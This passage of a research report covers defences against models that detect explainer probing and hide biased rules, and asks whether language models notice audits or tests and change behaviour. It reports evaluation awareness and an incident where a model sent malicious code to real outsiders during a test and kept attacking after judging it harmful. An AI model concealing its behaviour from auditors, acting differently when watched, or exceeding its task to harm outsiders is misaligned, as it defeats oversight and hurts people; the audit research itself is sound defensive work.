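The method needs relatively few queries. On COMPAS, KNN-CAD worked almost as well with 10% of the data, and the detection gap became stable after about 1,000 perturbed inputs, whereas explaining every case in the test data takes millions. Carmichael and Scheirer also suggest mixing the queries for different people so that the model doesn't receive a long run of near-identical inputs.

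### Discarding the suspicious answers

CAD-Defend uses the same scores to repair the explanation. When the explainer generates perturbed versions of a person's data, KNN-CAD scores the model's decision on each one. CAD-Defend discards the inputs that score below a threshold and replaces them with new ones until enough pass. The explainer then fits its surrogate to the inputs that passed. If too few pass, the auditor has to lower the threshold or limit the number of attempts.

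To measure the repair, Carmichael and Scheirer compared each explanation's ranking of the features with an ideal list that puts the feature the biased model used above all the others. They call the resulting rank correlation fidelity, but it measures what earlier sections called faithfulness, not the surrogate's fit to the perturbed responses. The ideal list doesn't rank the unused features among themselves, so even a good explanation scores well below 1, and it is better to compare scores with those for the open model than with 1.

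| Explainer and dataset | Open model | Concealing model, no defence | Concealing model, with CAD-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, COMPAS, one decoy | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| LIME, COMPAS, two decoys | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| LIME, German Credit | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| LIME, Communities and Crime, one decoy | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| LIME, Communities and Crime, two decoys | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| SHAP, COMPAS, one decoy | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
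| SHAP, COMPAS, two decoys | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| SHAP, German Credit | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime, one decoy | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime, two decoys | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

Fidelity rose in all ten cases. On COMPAS and German Credit, it nearly reached or slightly exceeded the open model's level, and the repaired attributions were also numerically close to the open model's. On COMPAS, race reappeared among the most important features.

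The SHAP results on Communities and Crime are harder to interpret. Concealment lowered fidelity by only 0.01, so fidelity barely reflected the problem CAD-Defend was supposed to fix. CAD-Defend also raised the open model's fidelity, from 0.08 to 0.20, so much of the improvement probably comes from fitting the surrogate to a more selective set of inputs. With LIME on the same dataset, the defence lowered the open model's fidelity from 0.21 to 0.16, so it can do harm when there is no concealment to correct.

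CAD-Defend partly failed in one case, with LIME and one decoy on Communities and Crime. It made the white share of the population appear more often as the second most important feature, but not as the most important. CAD-Detect still caught this model, although its gap of 0.12 was at the edge of the range that worked. An auditor would have known that something was wrong but would not have had a reliable account of what the model was using.

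### How realistic do the perturbed inputs have to be?

CAD-Defend lets the explainer generate unusual inputs and then discards anomalous outputs. The main alternative is to generate inputs that the model can't easily distinguish from real ones. If the model classifies a perturbed input as real, it applies its real rule, and the surrogate learns about that rule.

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2020 experiment on COMPAS with models that varied in how well they recognised perturbed inputs, as measured by F1 score, where 1 is perfect recognition. LIME kept identifying race until the F1 score reached roughly 0.75, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.5 but declined more gradually. An auditor using LIME could therefore gain a lot from samples that are only moderately hard to recognise.

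Chauhan and colleagues also tried multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combined score stayed accurate up to an F1 score of about 0.75 and then declined more slowly than LIME's. But they tested it only against models designed to mislead LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison needs one designed to mislead the combination. Multiplication also has a weakness, since a feature that either explainer scores at zero gets a combined score of zero.

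Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, replaced LIME's random noise with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces synthetic rows and a second learns to tell them from real ones. The first network received the categorical values of the person under examination, such as race or type of offence, so that its rows would resemble that person. In a stricter version, the second network also filtered out rows that looked unrealistic. The table gives the percentage of explanations that ranked the sensitive feature first or, in the last column, among the top ten of 100.

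| Sampling method | COMPAS, first | German Credit, first | Communities and Crime, first | Communities and Crime, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIME | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Generated rows | 99.7 | 61.2 | 2.2 | 31.3 |
| Generated rows with filter | 99.9 | 60.8 | 7.0 | 84.0 |
| The same, when the provider has the auditor's generator | 84.3 | 28.8 | 6.2 | 83.2 |

The last row is the most relevant to a real audit, because an auditor may well use published software that the provider can also download. The method still beat ordinary LIME in that case, but on German Credit it ranked gender first less than a third of the time. It was also much better at including the sensitive feature in a long list than at ranking it first. In Communities and Crime, an auditor would usually have had to read past the top feature to find it, but it was usually in the top ten.

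### gLIME and gSHAP

*Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares several ways of generating realistic rows. (The title refers to the Volkswagen cars whose software recognised emissions tests.) A survey, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), calls this approach focused sampling.

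The modified explainers are called gLIME and gSHAP, with "g" for generator. gLIME generates complete new rows, while gSHAP generates reference rows and uses their values to replace the absent columns of the real row. In a dataset of house sizes and prices, for example, ordinary SHAP may give a large house the price of a small one, which makes the row easy to recognise as artificial. A generator that has learned how size and price are related, and that produces rows similar to the house being explained, is more likely to supply a plausible price.

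TreeEnsemble, which learns the relationships between columns with a set of random decision trees, was the best generator overall. With it, gLIME ranked race first in every COMPAS explanation, and gender first in 92% to 100% of German Credit explanations. This held whether the provider had prepared for ordinary LIME or for any of the three generators in the study, including TreeEnsemble. On Communities and Crime, gLIME with TreeEnsemble never ranked the sensitive feature first. With a neural generator, gLIME ranked it first in up to 40% of cases there, but never on German Credit.

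Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that Communities and Crime is difficult because many of its 100 columns depend on one another. For example, the population shares of different ethnic groups are constrained by their total. A generator that misses such a constraint produces rows that a model can detect as artificial. Saito and colleagues' method had its worst results on the same dataset, which fits this explanation.

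gSHAP did less well, probably because it mixes real and generated values in the same row. On COMPAS with one decoy, ordinary SHAP ranked race first in 43% of explanations. With TreeEnsemble, this rose to 80% or 93%, depending on whether the generator produced rows close to the defendant or from the whole population. But when the provider had prepared for TreeEnsemble, the figures fell to 23% and 20%, slightly below the 25% for ordinary SHAP in the same test. With two decoys, part of the benefit survived: the whole-population version still ranked race first in 50% of explanations, against 25% for ordinary SHAP, but the version that generated rows close to the defendant managed only 24%.

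An older method, IME, resisted the attack comparatively well without modification. It also estimates Shapley values, but it averages the effects of individual columns over random orders and real rows instead of fitting a surrogate. It ranked the sensitive feature first in 77% of explanations for COMPAS, 67% for German Credit and 7.5% for Communities and Crime with one decoy. Its main drawback is needing more model queries.

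Better sampling can also make concealment less useful to the provider. A model that can't reliably separate real cases from perturbed ones will sometimes apply its harmless rule to real people. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja measured this on COMPAS by varying how certain the model had to be that a case was real before using race. When the provider had prepared for gLIME with TreeEnsemble, the biased rule decided 54% of real cases at the middle setting, and gLIME ranked race first in 75% of explanations. At the most cautious setting, gLIME never ranked race first, but the biased rule decided only 14% of real cases.

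SHAP's own samples had a similar effect in Carmichael and Scheirer's German Credit test. The model that misled SHAP followed its biased rule for only 83% of real applicants, while the one that misled LIME followed it for nearly all of them. A provider may therefore have to apply a biased rule to fewer people in order to hide it, though this doesn't protect those still subject to the rule.

Realistic sampling also changes the explanations of models that weren't built to mislead. For one such model, a random forest on COMPAS, switching from LIME to gLIME with TreeEnsemble changed each attribution by 0.116 on average, while switching from SHAP to gSHAP changed it by 0.029. The gLIME explanations may be just as valid, but an auditor shouldn't compare them directly with LIME results from an earlier year.

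### Neighbourhood SHAP and knockoffs

A generator can be hard to train, and some defences use real rows more directly. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which fills in absent columns mainly from people who resemble the person under examination. For each set *S* of columns that are present, it replaces SHAP's simple average over reference people with a weighted one:

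$$v(S) \approx \frac{\sum_i d_i\, f(x_S, x^*_i)}{\sum_i d_i}, \qquad d_i = \exp\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f(x_S, x^*_i)$ is the model's output for a row that keeps the person's own values in *S* and takes the rest from reference person *i*. $D_i$ is the distance between the two people on the columns taken from *i*. With σ set to 1, a reference person at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.37 and one at distance 3 gets about 0.0001. The model still receives the odd-looking rows, but they have little influence on the result. Because the rows are the same for every σ, the auditor can try other values without querying the model again.

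Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found that smaller neighbourhoods made the attributions more robust against concealing models. Neighbourhood SHAP also uses a different baseline. It explains why a person's score differs from the average for similar people, whereas ordinary SHAP explains why it differs from the population average. If a score is high for the population but lower than every similar person's, a feature's attribution can be positive under one method and negative under the other.

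The method turns into Kernel SHAP as σ grows. When σ shrinks, the replacement values approach the person's own, so all the attributions tend to zero. Small neighbourhoods also give noisy results where there are few similar people, which could make the method least reliable for small minorities. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the attributions over a range of σ, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on σ.

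Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the columns in a table. *Interpretable Machine Learning and Generative Modeling with Mixed Tabular Data* (Blesch, 2024) includes a paper Blesch wrote with Wright and Watson that uses them to supply SHAP's replacement values. If the knockoffs are valid, swapping any set of real columns with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.

This is very close to what SHAP needs. A perturbed row keeps some real columns and takes the others from the copies, so across many people such rows have the same distribution as real ones. The explainer can create the copies once, in advance, instead of estimating the absent columns separately for every possible set of present columns. A table with 20 columns has over a million such sets.

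Blesch and her co-authors report that knockoffs protected SHAP effectively in experiments with real and simulated data. According to Baniecki and Biecek, the real-data test used a credit dataset and a rule-based model. The theoretical guarantee depends on having valid knockoffs, and researchers are still studying how best to generate them. If the copies don't preserve a relationship between two columns, mixed rows will break that relationship and become recognisable again.

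### When realistic sampling credits a column the model never uses

Conditional sampling produces realistic rows by drawing each absent value from its distribution given the values that are present. However, it can assign importance to a column that the model doesn't use.

In an invented example, a loan model returns 1 for applicants with a high income and 0 for everyone else. The data table also records whether each applicant lives in a wealthy district, but the model ignores this. Half of the applicants have a high income, half live in a wealthy district, and the two columns match for 90% of them. The auditor wants to explain why an applicant with a high income in a wealthy district scored 1.

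If SHAP replaces an absent income with one from a random applicant, the expected score without income is 0.5, whatever the district. Income gets an attribution of 0.5 and district gets 0. With conditional sampling, the expected score is still 0.5 when both columns are absent, but it rises to 0.9 when the district is known, because 90% of people in wealthy districts have a high income. District gets half of that 0.4 rise, or 0.2, and income gets the remaining 0.3.

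| How the explainer fills in absent columns | Attribution of income | Attribution of district |
|---|---|---|
| From random applicants | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional on the columns present | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Neighbourhood SHAP, if each mismatch halves a person's weight | 0.28 | −0.05 |

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues mention this problem with conditional sampling and argue that their method avoids it when the neighbourhood is small enough. In this example, a moderate neighbourhood still gives district a small negative attribution. When both columns are absent, people who match the applicant on both get more weight, and most of them have a high income. Once the district is present, only the income has to match, so the expected score drops slightly.

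The problem arises because the replacement for income depends on whether district is present. Methods that reuse one set of replacement values for every combination of columns, such as gSHAP and knockoffs, assign an expected attribution of exactly zero to any column the model does not read. However, their rows may be less realistic. gSHAP's mixed rows are easier to recognise than gLIME's complete ones, and knockoffs avoid this weakness only if they are valid.

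However, an auditor may want the conditional answer. Suppose the model decides by district, and the other column is race, with the same 90% match. The model never reads race, so ordinary SHAP gives race an attribution of zero. Conditional sampling gives it 0.2, from which the auditor can see that the decisions track race through a proxy. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* argues for realistic sampling, warning that Shapley values based on unrealistic rows can hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive attributes.

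*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* gives a reason to keep some unrealistic rows. It proves that a feature with a small aggregate SHAP value can safely be dropped if the aggregate covers every combination of column values that would occur if the columns were independent. Some of these combinations, such as a large house at the price of a small one, may never occur in reality, so the guarantee requires some inputs that a concealing model could easily recognise.

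An auditor should therefore state which question the attributions answer. To support a claim that the model doesn't read race, the auditor needs replacement values that don't depend on race. A claim that the model's decisions don't track race requires taking the relationships between columns into account. If the auditor runs both versions and race scores zero under the first but well above zero under the second, a proxy is a likely explanation, though a model that conceals its use of race could produce the same pattern.

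### What the tests leave out

The biased models in these experiments were extremely simple. In Carmichael and Scheirer's COMPAS test, the model labelled African American defendants high-risk and everyone else low-risk. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja used similar one-column rules, as did Saito and colleagues. Such rules are useful for research because the researchers know the correct explanation, but they also make the hidden behaviour very consistent. A real lending model might combine dozens of columns and give race a small role that matters only for borderline applicants. Its decisions would differ less from those of a harmless model, so KNN-CAD would have fewer anomalies to find, and even a perfect explanation might not rank race first.

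All the defences need real data. KNN-CAD needs a reference set, the generators need training rows, and Neighbourhood SHAP needs data on similar people. Carmichael and Scheirer assume that the auditor collects this data independently, but acknowledge that this can be difficult or expensive. If the provider supplies it, the provider can choose which cases to include. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja would give inspectors a legal right to the training data of sensitive models. That would help to train a generator, but the auditor would still want some independent cases to check that the training data resembles the people the model now decides about.

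Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a provider that conceals its rule only occasionally, though they cite an earlier finding that infrequently manipulated explanations can be difficult to detect. CAD-Detect compares averages, so the gap between them would shrink as fewer inputs were affected and could fall below the threshold. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja came closest to such a test with their cautious settings, but they varied how certain the model had to be about each case and did not switch concealment on and off over time.

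The evidence also comes mostly from tabular data. In Baniecki and Biecek's survey, every defence against this type of concealment was tested on tables, and only Neighbourhood SHAP was also tested on images, which were handwritten digits. The survey lists language-specific attacks among the problems that no defence clearly addresses. It is unclear how KNN-CAD would work on long prompts, where two texts can be close by most measures of distance and still require opposite answers. Deleting sentences at random, as ContextCite does, also leaves abrupt gaps in a document, and the generators described here can't fill them because they only produce table rows.

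CAD-Detect's baseline is another weakness, because it assumes that the model's decisions on the auditor's real cases show its normal behaviour. That assumption holds if the model would decide the same cases the same way for a customer. If the model applies the harmless rule to everything the auditor sends, its decisions on real and perturbed inputs will be consistent, and the gap between them will look normal.

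## Could a language model notice this kind of probing and act on it?

The concealing classifiers described above work because their designers gave them a way to detect perturbed inputs and a second rule to apply to them. A large language model might behave similarly even though nobody designed it to mislead. It has learned from so much text that it may be able to tell when half the sentences of a document are missing, and it might then respond differently to the explainer's queries than to a customer's.

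### Recognition, response and concealment

That worry combines three claims, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. *Recognition* means that the model can tell a perturbed prompt from an ordinary one. *Response* means that recognising the perturbation changes its answer. *Concealment* means that the change hides what drives its answers to ordinary prompts.

Suppose the model recognises all seven incomplete versions of the meeting prompt and becomes slightly less confident, so that each scores 0.1 less than before. The equally weighted surrogate then gives *a* and *b* 0.325 each instead of 0.3, and *c* 0.225 instead of 0.2. A reader would draw the same conclusion as before, even though the model recognised the probing and responded to it. Concealment requires a response that depends on which parts are present. In the scaffolding example, the scores for incomplete prompts depended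 only on *c*, which raised the attribution of *c* to 0.725.

A model's answer can also change without the model detecting the probing. A classifier that labels a picture of a flatworm "crossword puzzle" because of black squares in the image has a missingness bias, but this doesn't show that it detected the probing.

Some explainers also don't let a model say what it has recognised. ContextCite, for example, scores an existing answer, so the model can't write that the prompt seems incomplete. Recognising this could still change the probabilities, but an auditor who saw only those probabilities couldn't tell why they had changed.

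### Noise inside the network

The clearest evidence of recognition comes from interfering with the model's internals rather than altering its prompts. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero (2026) tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Olmo, Qwen and Seed families. They left the prompts unchanged and disturbed the activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it processes each word.

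They did this for one sentence at a time, at every layer of the network, using either dropout or Gaussian noise. Dropout sets each number to zero with a chosen probability and scales up the remaining numbers to compensate. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to each number.

The easiest task was localisation. The prompt contained the same sentence twice, the researchers disturbed one copy, and the model had to identify which one. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. Most models were still right 90% of the time when the sentence was only three tokens long.

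The researchers tested whether the models simply pick a disturbed sentence, whatever the question. They disturbed one of two sentences on different topics and asked, for example, which was about animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would get half of these questions right, but at the strengths used in the later experiments, the models got at least 95% right. In a further check, most models did not rate the disturbed sentences as less probable text, so they weren't just picking the stranger-looking sentence.

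Next, the researchers showed the models a single sentence and asked whether a perturbation had occurred, yes or no. This is closer to what a model would have to do during an audit, because it has no intact copy to compare. They chose a separate range of perturbation strengths for each model, from too weak to locate up to the strongest at which the model still answered the topic questions reliably.

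| Condition | How often models answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| No disturbance (false alarms) | at most 12.6%, for every model |
| Weakest setting | at most 16.2%, for every model |
| Strongest dropout | at least 66.0%, for most models |
| Strongest noise | at least 95.9%, for most models |
| Disturbed sentence, but a question whose answer is "no" | at most 17.1%, for every model |

The last row, from control questions such as whether an English sentence was in French, shows that the disturbance didn't make the models say "yes" to everything. Llama3.1-8B, Olmo3.1-32B and Gemma4-31B did worse than the others on the main question. Olmo rarely said "yes" even though it could locate the disturbed sentence. This may be because one stage of fine-tuning had made it more inclined to answer "no" to any question without a clear answer, including whether a coin had landed on heads.

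Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate as both dropout and noise grew stronger. Qwen3-32B was strongly biased towards the word "dropout", so it correctly identified noise in only 14.5% of cases at the strongest setting. When the labels were "masking" and "jitter", it identified noise in 86.7% of cases. None of 50 unrelated label pairs, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. Most of the other models could learn the distinction from labelled examples in the prompt.

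These are careful experiments, but they perturb internal activations, not prompt text. When an explainer deletes a sentence, the network processes the remaining words just as if a user had typed only those, so there is no noise to detect. The models also had to answer a direct question about perturbation, and the study didn't test whether they would have behaved differently on an unrelated task. The study is evidence that a model can report some kinds of abnormal processing when asked, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would recognise a missing paragraph.

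### Are models that report injected concepts introspecting?

Earlier research disturbed activations by adding a steering vector, a pattern associated with a particular concept, such as the sea. The researchers then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, Lindsey reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 could sometimes identify the concept, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues extended the finding to an open model.

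Critics dispute how far this counts as introspection (e.g. Comsa and Shanahan; Lederman and Mahowald). Injecting a pattern that stands for the sea also makes the model more likely to produce words about the sea, so a model that answers "the sea" may be reporting on its own state or just producing the word that the injection made more likely.

The LawZero experiments avoid this problem because they use random noise, which has no topic. They don't settle the dispute, because nobody knows how the models detect the noise. Fornasiere and colleagues speculate that models track how far the activations for a sentence are from their usual range. Whether that counts as introspection depends partly on how the term is defined.

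The dispute over introspection has limited bearing on surrogate-based explanations. An explanation could be wrong even if the model did not introspect, as long as some internal signal of missing text affected its answer. And a model with excellent access to its own activations might still fail to detect that a paragraph had been removed from a document.

### Deleted sentences and placeholder words

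No published study appears to have deleted parts of a user's prompt and tested whether the model recognises the deletion, though a small one could easily have escaped notice. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who altered text the model itself had written.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. They tested four large open models on science questions, general exam questions and competition mathematics, and altered half of the texts. When the models weren't warned that edits were possible, they did no better than chance at detecting them. With a warning, they usually did only a little better. Even when the second half of the reasoning was deleted, most results on the science and general questions were not significantly better than chance.

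When the researchers told the models how one step had been changed and asked them to locate the change, accuracy depended heavily on the type of edit. On the general exam questions, the models located a deleted step only a few percent of the time, but they located an inserted step unrelated to the problem between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. In a related test that asked whether an edit had happened, accuracy fell well below chance when the inserted step was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the text around it. Deletions were harder to find because the models recognised text that looked out of place, and a deletion adds no text.

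This suggests that the replacement value matters a lot. A placeholder such as "UNKWORDS" or a mask token appears in every perturbed prompt and almost never in an ordinary one, so a model could easily tell them apart. Deleting a sentence, however, may leave no trace. Without *c*, the meeting prompt contains only the deadline and the rule for finding the meeting day, which is still a natural request.

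Other deletions leave traces. Without *b*, the prompt refers to a deadline that it never gives, although careless users send prompts like that too. A list may jump from the second point to the fourth, or "she" may refer to nobody. Such traces probably add up when an explainer removes half of a 98-sentence document, as ContextCite does, whereas a leave-one-out test leaves one gap at most. To make recognition less likely, an auditor could therefore delete whole sentences instead of masking words, and delete fewer at a time. Deletion can still cause missingness bias, as the medical exam questions showed.

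A model can also react to altered text without reporting it. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" with a random word such as "scarf" while a model was writing its answer. Across 19 open models, each swap made later words less predictable to the model. Between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of replies, depending on the model, but stated that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1%. Some apologised for a mistake they hadn't made or blamed a typo in the user's question.

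Tampering with the word "the" is far more disruptive than removing a sentence, so these rates don't apply to explainers. But the study shows why an auditor who finds no comments about missing text in a model's replies has only weak evidence that the gaps didn't change its answers.

Both studies used open models. Napa and colleagues expect the best proprietary models to be better at detecting edits, but the companies that provide those models don't let outsiders insert altered reasoning. A user's prompt is easier to alter, so this restriction wouldn't stop researchers from testing the strongest models on prompts with deleted sentences.

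### Evaluation awareness

Research on evaluation awareness, a language model's recognition that it is being tested, offers better evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour. Developers now measure this awareness routinely. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural evaluation, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The rate was higher in scenarios about shutdown and high autonomy.

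A model may recognize that it is being tested without saying so in its output. Anthropic measured this unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview and also tried inhibiting the internal representations behind it. If a model's answers change when researchers suppress its awareness of a test, the awareness was affecting those answers.

Models can also recognise that they are being graded during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as quoted by Fornasiere and colleagues, reports that recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". According to a secondary source, Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the same document, about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks that tempt models to exploit the grader showed hidden awareness of being graded. This awareness affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself. A change in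 presentation could still mislead an explainer that scores the exact wording of an answer, because the score would change even if the substance stayed the same.

The most detailed recent figures come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test with internet access, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked people unconnected to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unauthorised actions affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then built 100 similar simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

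| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Recognising that an environment is artificial can make a model more or less restrained, depending on what it takes the situation to be. GPT-6 Astra nearly always recognised that its environment was artificial, yet it attacked in about a third of runs. It might have attacked less if it had taken the targets for real people. In replays of the original incident, however, Järviniemi and colleagues found that suspecting a test of their conduct generally led models not to attack.

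Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as a test of conduct 45% of the time. Newer Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often and attacked much less. AISI can't say how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from awareness of the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

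A model's answers about its situation also don't reliably show what it acts on. In one experiment, researchers edited a summary of earlier work given to Mythos 5, adding facts that showed the model's target was a real person. After about four such edits, the model answered more often than not, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. Similarly, a model might report gaps in a prompt but answer as usual, or fail to report gaps that affect its answer.

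These findings make it plausible that a recent model would respond to an audit it recognised. But the models in these tests had clues such as long tasks, simulated websites and a moral temptation, none of which appear in a loan application with a few sentences removed. Models can also fail to recognise realistic tests. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, reports a test setup whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use.

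If the model recognised the audit and changed its behaviour for all prompts, the auditor would see no mismatch between intact and perturbed prompts, as with CAD-Detect. The explanation would correctly describe the model's behaviour during the audit, but that behaviour would differ from its behaviour in ordinary use. If only the gaps triggered the change, the intact prompts would still show the ordinary behaviour, and the auditor could look for a mismatch.

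### Does a model know which part of its prompt matters?

A model would need some idea of what drives its answers to hide it deliberately. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested this ability in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. In one of their nine main tasks, they divided a prompt into three components, removed each in turn and measured how often the model's answer changed. Separately, they showed the model the full prompt and asked which component, if removed, would change its answer the most. This amounts to asking which component has the highest leave-one-out score.

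In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 was asked how many hours two people would need to finish a 360-piece puzzle. The prompt also told it to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. The model ignored that instruction and gave the correct answer, one hour, in all five runs. Removing the instruction did not change the answer, but removing the requirement to answer in hours changed it every time, usually to 60. When asked, however, the model predicted that removing the instruction to give a smaller number, the most conspicuous part of the prompt, would matter most.

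Six leading models averaged 0.812 on this task, where 1 is perfect, but the scoring is generous. By default, the benchmark runs each version of the prompt once and accepts any component that ties for first place. If no removal changes the answer, all three components tie and any choice counts as correct. Zeng and colleagues therefore also score each model against a simple rule based only on how common each answer is, where 0 means no better than the rule and 1 is the maximum. The best of 18 models averaged 0.147 on this second score across the nine tasks.

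Models also misjudged the effects of much simpler edits. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that their answers to an arithmetic problem would stay the same if the researchers added a false weight to it. With the false weight added, GPT-5.5 changed its answer in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten.

The models also did not have a consistent advantage in predicting themselves. After training on one of the tasks, a Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model could, although Qwen was better than a GPT-OSS model at predicting Qwen's behaviour. Correct answers may therefore come from general knowledge of how language models behave.

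This is modest evidence against skilful, deliberate concealment, at least by the models tested. It isn't evidence about recognition, because the model learns of the removal from the question. It also doesn't rule out concealment without self-knowledge. The scaffolded classifiers hid their use of race even though they couldn't have answered questions about themselves. Training could in principle give a language model a similar habit of answering incomplete prompts by a different rule, without enabling it to describe that rule.

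### A matched-prompt experiment

The missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect by comparing each ablated prompt with a naturally written prompt that contains the same information. If the model gives similar answers to both, it is responding to the information that remains. If the answers differ, it may be responding to the gaps left by the ablation.

For the meeting prompt with *b* removed, the ablated version would keep the other two sentences unchanged. The natural version might read: "Our meeting is the day after the deadline, and we usually meet on Fridays. Which day will it be?" Its writer should see only the remaining facts, and another person should check that nothing was added or lost. A third version would put a placeholder where the deleted sentence was. The experiment should include prompts with one unit missing and prompts with half the units missing, since the number of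 traces probably matters.

Rewriting a prompt changes its wording as well as closing its gaps, and the wording alone could change the answer. To separate the two effects, the researchers would also rewrite the complete prompt. Let *f*(*S*) be the model's score when the explainer keeps only the units in *S*, let *n*(*S*) be its score on the natural prompt with the same content, and let *F* be the full set of units. The effect of the gaps is then

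$$D(S) = \bigl[f(S) - n(S)\bigr] - \bigl[f(F) - n(F)\bigr]$$

The second bracket subtracts the effect of rewording, assuming this effect is about the same for short and long prompts. Several writers should produce each natural version so one person's style doesn't determine the result.

*D* also shows how much the gaps distort the explanation. In an unpenalised least-squares fit, the attributions from the ablated prompts minus those from the natural prompts are exactly the attributions from a surrogate fitted to *D*. If *D* is −0.1 for every incomplete meeting prompt, each attribution changes by only 0.025. If the model follows the scaffolded rule on ablated prompts and its ordinary rule on natural ones, *a* and *b* lose 0.275 each and *c* gains 0.525. (With the lasso, which ContextCite uses, the researchers would have to fit the two surrogates separately and compare them.)

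The researchers would need to measure recognition separately from the scored answers, because a question about missing text would alert the model. In one set of runs, they could let the model reason and answer freely, and count how often it mentions a gap. In another, they could ask whether someone had removed part of the prompt. Some models tend to say "yes" to such questions, so the researchers should also ask about natural prompts and use the false-alarm rate to judge how much of the apparent recognition is real. Showing the model both versions and asking which one had been cut would avoid that bias. This test would need about 800 independent pairs to distinguish 55% accuracy from guessing.

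| Recognition | Ablated and natural answers | Attributions | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | similar | similar | no sign that the gaps matter |
| Yes | similar | similar | the model recognises the gaps but answers as usual |
| Yes | different | similar | the model responds, but the explanation survives |
| No | different | different | missingness bias, or recognition that the tests missed |
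| Yes | different | different | recognition may be distorting the explanation |

Even the last result wouldn't prove that recognition caused the distortion. Prompts with severe gaps are easier to recognise and harder to answer, so recognition and distortion could increase together even if one didn't cause the other. With an open model, researchers could look for an internal representation of missing text and inhibit it, as Anthropic has done for evaluation awareness. If the distortion disappeared while the model still performed normally on other tasks, recognition would be the likely cause. With a closed model, they could add a note that gives a harmless reason for the gaps, such as that the text is an extract, and see whether the answers moved closer to those for the natural prompts.

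The experiment also needs a model with a known fault. Researchers could train one to follow a different rule on incomplete prompts and check that the comparison reveals the change in rule. Without this check, finding no difference might only mean that the test was too weak.

Matched prompts would miss a model that detects the auditor instead of the gaps, because its answers to both versions would be equally guarded and *D* would be close to zero. Catching such a model would require some of the natural prompts to come from real users or reach the model through ordinary customer accounts.

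## What can a surrogate explanation prove about a complex model?

A surrogate-based explanation proves very little about a complex model's behaviour on new inputs, unless the reader already knows something about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove this for several kinds of explanation in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. Their results apply whether or not the provider is honest, because they concern which models could have produced both the prediction and the explanation a person has seen.

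### What an explanation rules out

The framework starts with a class of models, *F*, which represents what the person already knows. It might contain every decision tree with at most three levels, or every model that a certain training method can produce. Suppose the model *f* gives the output $f(x_0)$ for the real input $x_0$, and the explainer returns the explanation $E(f,x_0)$. Günther and colleagues then define two sets:

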